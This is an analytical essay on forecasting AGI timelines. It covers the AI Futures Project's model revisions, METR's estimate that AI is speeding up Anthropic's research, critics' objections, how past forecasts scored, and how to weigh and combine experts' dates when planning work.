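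Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, it shortens the forecast by a little over six months, roughly a third of the total change in his median.

Opus 4.6 therefore influenced the forecast in two ways. Its measured time horizon supported the faster trend, and Kokotajlo's impression of it led him to lower the level of capability the forecast required. Both changes may be right, because how capable a system is and how capable it needs to be are different questions. But if Opus 4.6 impressed him mainly by finishing long tasks, he counted the same evidence twice.

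*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) provided another check, without using the model, by comparing the scenario's predictions with events. It found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028, close to Kokotajlo's new median.

### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

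The time-horizon method still depended on disputed guesses about the required horizon and the shape of horizon growth. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods.

The one they trusted most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If the uplift is *U* today, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *A*, and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, then the wait is

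*d* × log₂[(*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's medians were *U* = 2, *A* = 20 and *d* = 5. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings of five months each, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

| Uplift today | Uplift required | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
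| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |

The forecast depends little on the required uplift, which is the method's main advantage. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure that the full model implies, adds less than four months. The forecast depends far more on the present uplift, and the evidence for that is poor. The 1.04 figure is the low end of METR's results from a study of software developers. METR thinks these results are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff in April 2026.

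An earlier Anthropic survey had given 1.25, but that was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool, whereas the later figure of 4 was a geometric mean. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change of method. METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size and question framing of a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Kokotajlo allowed for some exaggeration by choosing an uplift of 2 and a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

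The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's annual revenue rises with its systems' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and the model calculates when that would happen. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the authors expected this to slow and assumed growth of five to seven times a year.

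All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same person chose the parameters for each method and all three feed into the same model of computing power and automation. An error in that model would affect every date. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

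The full forecasts for the Automated Coder still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Their co-author Brendan Halstead gave a median of January 2029, with an interval ending in 2050. Lifland gave a median of January 2030, with an interval ending in 2070.

The AI Futures Project also clarified what it was forecasting. Its documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention, although some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. Since August, all its dates have been based on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A planner who thinks a slowdown is likely should therefore move the dates later.

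### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the evidence behind the largest revision. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, had invited METR to examine its internal data. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of companies' AI systems.

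Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

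The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could conclude that progress was steady apart from one sudden jump. Data from unreleased models makes that conclusion much harder to defend.

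A faster rate of progress doesn't show what caused it. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. Other causes had probably contributed more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

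Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The hidden evidence may well make a stronger case than the public evidence, but a reader has to take METR's word for how strong. (In a companion review by METR, the same team thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.)

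### Filtering the model

Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to estimate the speed-up caused by AI alone, and got a rate of progress 1.7 times the historical one. Rough arithmetic gives the same answer, because 1.9 is 0.9 above the historical rate of 1, and adding back 80% of that 0.9 gives 1.72. A rate of 1.7 would put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Three months earlier, even the model with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The December model had moved the dates later largely by assuming that AI would help researchers less before it could do all the coding. If METR is right, that change made this part of the forecast less accurate.

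The AI Futures Project did not change the model but filtered the model's simulated futures, each of which has its own parameter values. It kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The new forecast from these futures had a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. When the project also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in most of the futures it had kept.

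Filtering has an advantage over adjusting a date by hand because it changes all the parameters together consistently. It also shows what else would have to be true. In the median surviving simulation, for example, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, a claim people can test directly.

But every surviving simulation still uses the same equations. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the surviving simulations match the speed-up only because they have unusual parameter values, and those values then determine all the later dates. The authors looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

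A surprise this large should also reduce trust in the equations. The speed-up had a 4% chance of happening if the equations are right. Suppose it had a 40% chance if they are wrong, and that someone was 90% sure of the equations before November. The two possibilities then have weights of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.040, so confidence in the equations falls from 90% to 47%. The filtered date therefore deserves only about half the weight it seems to have.

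This calculation treats the 1.7 as a fact, as the filter does, although the figure depends on a guess. If METR's evidence is five times as likely when the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as when it is smaller, a prior probability of 4% for a speed-up that large rises to only 17%. Reaching 50% would require evidence that is 24 times as likely, and because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge whether METR's is that strong. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same 80% share gives an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.32, just above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for the year.

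The authors didn't rely on the filter alone. They compared it with several simpler methods for dating a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
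| Extending Anthropic's graph of how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid 2028 |

The authors settled on 2027 and called for a pause or slowdown. Kokotajlo, previously the most aggressive of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. That forecast is the right comparison for the 2027 date, because his August median of November 2027 was for the easier Automated Coder milestone.

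The simpler methods protect the conclusion against some errors in the model's equations, but less against errors in the data, because most of them depend on Anthropic's records, its employees' opinions or METR's estimate. If the employees exaggerate or the acceleration is temporary, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

### What the sceptics replied

The main dispute is over how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated about 10 times. Cotra reasoned that some progress comes from extra training compute, which AI does not speed up, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend,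 labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's estimate is higher because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, noted that this roughly matches the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first accepted similar reasoning but came to think such figures were too high to believe. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli converts this into about a 1.3-fold speed-up.

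The OpenAI answers weaken the case for a 10-fold speed-up, but they don't show that the true figure is 1.3. Researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. They also work at a different company. The polls at Anthropic are no better as evidence, since staff answered them with emoji reactions on Slack.

A stronger objection, from Tadepalli, is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not the compute used for experiments. Companies have good reason to give researchers more experiment compute as they become more productive, so it probably grew faster than before. If it did, AI would account for less of the speedup, and Cotra's 10-fold figure, which assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend, would be too high. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling experiment compute relative to trend would by itself speed up overall progress by a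 factor of 1.24.

Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Another advance in training methods could have contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and METR itself thinks that acceleration had causes other than AI.

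Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it may have done so by writing code and running experiments quickly while people decided what to try. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to make those decisions itself, and in the futures that survived the filter, AI can typically already make them as well as a median human researcher. In August, Halstead had cited some support for this assumption from preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, though only on tasks whose answers can be checked. Rather than wait for 2027 to pass, forecasters could test AI on more open-ended problems to learn sooner whether the filtered dates are credible.

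Tadepalli also objects to the forecast for the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Many people who expect AGI late think that AI could automate AI research and still need years to gather data in other fields. METR's assessment contains no evidence about this step. Someone who accepts the whole assessment could therefore move their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher years earlier, but their date for AGI by much less.

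### How to keep track of adjustments

A forecaster who records the direction and size of each adjustment separately can later withdraw one without changing the others. For example, someone starting from a model's median might keep a record like this one, with invented sizes.

| Reason | Change to the median | Does the model already include it? | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered mistakes in the model | 12 months later | No | After outsiders test its equations |
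| Shortage of training data | 6 months later | No | If AI-generated data proves good enough |
| An impressive new coding system | None | Yes, through its time horizon | If it does well on work the benchmark leaves out |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | None | Yes, after filtering | If other companies' data differ |

The third column prevents double counting. For example, a funder who moves the November forecast's dates earlier because "METR says progress has doubled" is counting METR's assessment twice, since the forecast already includes it.

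The entry for undiscovered mistakes is the hardest to justify. The errors that critics found in the April 2025 model had mostly made its dates too early, so Lifland had some reason to move the next model's dates later. METR's estimate then suggested that the new model was too slow. When a forecaster doesn't know which way a model is wrong, it makes more sense to widen the range than to move the median. Halstead did something close to this in August. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%.

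After the November surprise, widening the forecast mostly means adding later dates. A median of February 2027 was only three months away, so the true date could not be much earlier than the median.

The research group from the earlier example, which has to choose among a fast, a slow and a mixed plan, could do this by averaging. Suppose the filtered model gives a 90% chance of early AGI, while a broader mix of expert opinion and other models gives 30%. If the group puts a weight of *w* on the filtered model, its probability is 0.3 + 0.6*w*. The slow plan is best if *w* is below about 17%, the mixed plan if it is between 17% and 43%, and the fast plan if it is higher. At the 47% confidence calculated earlier, the probability of early AGI is 58%, and the fast plan beats the mixed plan by only 7.1 to 6.8. If the group fully trusted the filtered model, the fast plan would appear to win by 9.3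 to 6.2. A group already following the mixed plan should switch if it believes the 90% figure, but at 58% even a small loss from reassigning staff would be a good reason not to.

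## Relying on expert judgement: forecasts scored against recent progress

Most people who need an AGI date have no model of their own and can't check anyone else's equations, so they have to decide whom to believe. The obvious test is who has been right so far. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI itself yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics can now be compared with what happened.

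### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, AI company leaders and himself with what had happened by October 2026. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He took many of the forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert now expects AGI by 2050 if it comes this century. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and says he made his formal forecasts there in a hurry.

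| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
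| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist missed by even more. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated progress, and Todd thinks they did so only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, a listener who allowed six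 to 18 months would have done well.

Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. The 2054 date is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, who were asked about problems as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of these 21 months later, although formally validating the result could take several years. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had come closer, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

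Forecasters were better at judging the economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. An education ministry that cares about the job market could have trusted them with little harm, but a team guarding against dangerous abilities would have been unprepared.

Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. Progress then stayed on the fast trend. He also misread low benchmark scores. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

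Averaging the forecasts from two trends gives a number that neither trend would produce. A decision-maker learns more from a forecaster who gives a figure for each trend and says how likely each is to continue.

### How far to trust the comparison

Todd has a stake in the finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But he reports his own worst misses, including the 7% for mathematics, and says that three or four figures in his March article were too slow.

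Checking forecasts before their deadlines also tends to reveal underestimates more readily than overestimates. If a forecast for December is too low, that can be clear by July, but if it's too high, nobody can be sure until December. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but in October he couldn't yet count it as a miss. This bias can't explain a FrontierMath score of 94% where he expected 32%, but it does weaken the claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress.

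How accurate company leaders' forecasts look depends on how one measures lateness. If a leader predicts something within six months and it takes 18, it is only a year late, but it took three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio held for a leader who expects AGI in three years, a listener would need to allow three to nine years, though nobody has tested the ratio over periods that long. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, is harsher. It lists misses by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025. But the site picks the most prominent predictions and grades them only as hits or misses, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true.

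Other forecasters did well over part of the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked a separate survey about the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected 60%. Epoch AI called that fairly close when it thought the result was 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%.

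The FrontierMath result fits poorly with Todd's conclusion. This group expected 40% by the end of 2025, whereas Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. A decision-maker would therefore have got a good forecast from this group and a bad one from the panel.

Older records are mixed too. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, and 38 of its questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts about six years later and judged their forecasts for 32 milestones about right overall. The case for moving superforecasters' dates earlier is fairly good, since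 they predicted the slowest progress in both the tournament and Todd's comparison, but neither shows how many years to subtract from an AGI date.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Even a specialist's careful forecast can go out of date in weeks. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

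In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. It had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By March 5, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

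A rough calculation shows how much of this revision depends on the noisy measurement. The table projects the horizon to the end of the ten months that remained after February, assuming it doubled every four months, as it had recently, or every seven months, as it had over the longer run.

| True horizon in February | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 30 hours | 14 hours |
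| 12 hours | 68 hours | 32 hours |

Only the lowest measurement combined with the slow trend gives less than 24 hours. Cotra was therefore right to raise her median, even though the measurement was poor. Her new guess of over 100 hours needs more support, because it implies a doubling time of about 3.3 months if the horizon really was 12 hours. She based it partly on other evidence, such as AI agents writing a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

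One result above a forecaster's 80th percentile proves little, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see this on one question in five. Cotra and Todd made the same mistake, which is more informative. Both started from a long-run trend and moved only part of the way towards the recent one.

Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much once they reach several weeks. People usually divide a year-long software project into smaller tasks, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't work fully. But if it works for most projects, AI could replace programmers without reaching the several-year horizon that some forecasters require.

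### What surveys can and cannot supply

A survey protects the decision-maker from one person's blind spots. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar, because "every task" includes physical work. Many people would say AGI had arrived long before machines met it.

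The researchers also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. The median answer was 2116, which is 69 years after the date for all tasks. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that the questions asked about feasibility, not adoption, which counts against Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as ability. A more likely explanation is that people think of different things when they hear "tasks" and "occupations".

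The form of the question also affects forecasts. Some respondents gave a probability for each year they were shown, while others gave a year for each probability they were shown. Both groups were describing the same kind of distribution, so their answers should have been similar on average. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing differences like this can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

The 2023 questions were almost identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes changes in the answers easier to interpret. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for machines outperforming people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the next year it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Researchers had clearly come to expect faster progress, even though neither date is one to plan around.

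Large surveys are also slow. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that Grace led another round in 2024, which produced the 2054 date for mathematics, but in October 2025 the results were still to come. By the time Todd could use them, AI seemed to have already solved such a problem. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, which avoids most of this delay, but wording remains a problem. In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A commenter objected that the question's framing did not support that summary, and the institute corrected it.

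A decision-maker can use a survey to learn how much informed people disagree and which way their opinions are moving. Anyone who quotes a date from a survey should also quote the question that respondents were asked.

### Whether a good record carries over to AGI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gave an early reason to doubt expert forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another widely. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time of writing.

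Most of those forecasters never saw their predictions tested within a few years, whereas people who predict benchmark scores do. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes. But he learned only how quickly benchmark scores rise, and AGI may depend on abilities that no current benchmark measures.

The recent questions are also less independent than they look. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose quickly because the same trend continued. Suppose a skilled forecaster gets such questions right 80% of the time, and someone who always predicts fast progress gets them right 50% of the time. A decision-maker initially thinks a given forecaster is equally likely to be either. Five correct answers on independent questions would raise the chance that the forecaster is skilled to 91%. If a single trend settled all five, they count as one correct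 answer and raise the chance to only 62%.

Superforecasters have answered far more questions, but mostly about other subjects. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) raises a similar problem about AI forecasters, which now match the best people on ordinary questions. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill declines on unusual ones. Human superforecasters do seem to be less skilled at forecasting AI progress. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. Those on the 2026 panel said 2047, although the two groups were forecasting different milestones.

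### What forecasters gain from their dates

Company leaders know about models that the public hasn't seen, and they also profit when investors expect AGI soon. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI attract money and political attention partly because they are almost impossible to check in the present. This fairly describes promises to transform civilisation, but it fits less well with predictions about the next six to 18 months, which Todd checked and found only slightly too optimistic.

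The panel's experts expect far slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. The leaders may be exaggerating, or they may know things the panel doesn't. METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were improving unusually fast, which suggests that inside knowledge explains some of the gap.

Company staff sometimes speak against their employers' immediate interests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. People who only wanted to raise their company's share price would be unlikely to ask for this. Belsunces Gonçalves would answer that talk of extreme danger can serve the industry by presenting the people who build AI as responsible guardians. The statement is therefore better evidence that the signatories take fast progress seriously than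 that they are right about it.

Independent forecasters have interests too, since someone who has spent years warning about AGI, or dismissing it, has a reputation to protect. Many also rely on the same evidence. Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all use METR's time horizons, so an error in METR's tasks could mislead them all in the same direction, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

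### Arguments without numbers

Experts often justify their dates by pointing to something current AI lacks, and a common example is continual learning. A new employee gets better at a job over months by remembering mistakes and picking up how colleagues work. A language model mostly stops learning when training ends. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but it doesn't build skill in the same way. If most jobs need that kind of learning, high benchmark scores will overstate how close AI is to replacing people.

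*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, from 80,000 Hours, also points readers to Toby Ord's arguments that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, is extremely inefficient, and that most recent gains came from letting models compute for longer on each problem. If so, further gains may become too expensive to sustain.

A decision-maker can use arguments like these to identify what a trend might not show and which evidence to watch for, but can't easily get a date from them. Even if continual learning is essential, researchers might solve it next year or in 20 years. They might also find that it isn't essential because long notes and frequent retraining work well enough.

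Such arguments can also fail quickly. In 2025, Robert de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights at the edge of human knowledge. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he dropped the argument because models were solving important open problems in mathematics. By then he was working with a company that sells AI forecasts. Todd had similarly underestimated progress in mathematics because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

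But Todd's qualitative arguments were often better than his numbers. He predicted that the main drivers of AI progress would keep working and that agents would be the next stage, and so far he has been right about both. His numbers for 2026 were mostly too low because those arguments included little about how fast progress would be.

A decision-maker can still use an argument without turning it into a date. Suppose the research group from the earlier example thinks early AGI has a 60% chance if AI doesn't need better continual learning, but only a 15% chance if it does. If *q* is the probability that better continual learning is necessary, the chance of early AGI is 0.60 − 0.45*q*. The slow plan is best when that chance is below 40%, which happens when *q* is above about 44%. The group therefore only has to decide whether *q* is above or below that threshold. The 60% and 15% are also judgements,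 so the group should check whether changing them would change the plan.

It helps if the person making the argument says in advance what would refute it. For example, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the Mythos model had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive (from the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). A reader who can't follow the rest of his reasoning can still watch for that evidence.

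### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges' median dates is a poor way for a decision-maker to combine their forecasts. Suppose three judges give the following forecasts (the numbers are invented).

| Judge | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 2028 | 60% | 90% |
| Independent forecaster | 2034 | 25% | 55% |
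| Academic researcher | 2050 | 5% | 20% |
| Average | 2037 | 30% | 55% |

The group should average the probabilities rather than the medians, because it needs probabilities for its decision. The average probability of AGI is 30% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% before the end of 2035. Averaging the medians instead gives 2037, which suggests that nothing urgent will happen for a decade.

Surveys rarely collect a probability for every year. Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. In the table, for example, the judges' average probability for the end of 2028 is 30%, but their median is 25%.

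An averaged distribution is also wider than most of the distributions it combines. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half the variation in its forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. If variation means variance, the combined distribution has about twice the variance of a typical expert's, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large. Planning with a single expert's interval therefore ignores about half of the uncertainty.

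Giving more weight to judges with better records can help a lot when there are enough results to identify them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Nobody has a comparable record on AGI. Todd's comparison might justify giving company leaders somewhat more weight than superforecasters on forecasts for the next year or two, but much less of that extra weight should carry over to forecasts for the 2030s.

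The group can also work out how much the weights matter. If it gives the company leader a weight of *w* and divides the rest equally between the other two judges, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is 0.15 + 0.45*w*. The mixed plan becomes better than the slow one when that chance reaches 40%, which requires a *w* of about 56%. The group can therefore stay with the slow plan unless it gives the company leader more weight than the other two judges combined.

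Even then, the group should keep the three forecasts as well as the average. If all three judges had said 30%, finding out which was the best forecaster would be worth nothing. With the forecasts in the table, the group would choose the fast plan if it knew the company leader was right and the slow plan if it knew either of the others was. If each judge is equally likely to be right, knowing which one is would raise the expected value from 8.4 to 9.2. So it's worth asking the judges what they expect to see in the next six months if their forecasts are right, and checking their answers before the group commits all its staff.

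## Choosing between a one-year plan and a five-year project

A research group can average its judges' forecasts and split its staff between plans, but someone deciding whether to start a book or a doctorate has only one career. In 2026, two well-informed people gave readers in that position very different advice.

Toby Ord thinks that people working on AI risk undervalue projects that need five years or more. His essay for Forethought gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Jurkovic (2026), who built the *AI 2027* timelines model with Lifland, tells most nontechnical people in AI safety, such as those in policy and advocacy, to switch to work that can produce results within 6 to 12 months in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Both discount slow projects in the same way but disagree about how much time is left.

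### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a project takes *t* years and is worth *V* if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, but nothing if it finishes later. Its expected value is

*V* × (the probability that transformative AI arrives more than *t* years from now).

Ord chose AI powerful enough to take over the world as his milestone because plans that mature after that point are likely to be badly disrupted.

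Ord uses the calculation to decide whether to write another book. After *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he thought there wasn't enough time for a second. Planning a book, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication and then waiting at least another year for it to influence anyone takes about five years. But Ord gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

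Suppose an author expects AI much sooner and sees only a 20% chance of having five years to finish the same book. Its expected value is then 20% of its full value. The last column of the table compares the book with a short project that is sure to finish in time.

| Chance of having five years | Share of the book's value that remains | How many times as valuable as the short project the book must be |
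|---|---|---|
| 80% (Ord) | 80% | 1.25 |
| 20% (illustrative) | 20% | 5 |

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can remain the best after a modest discount. Even a project that finishes in 2038, his median date, only has to be twice as good as a short one, and far more projects are twice as good than five times as good.

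By the same arithmetic, an author whose book would be worth as much as three short projects needs a forecast only precise enough to tell whether the chance of having five years is above one in three.

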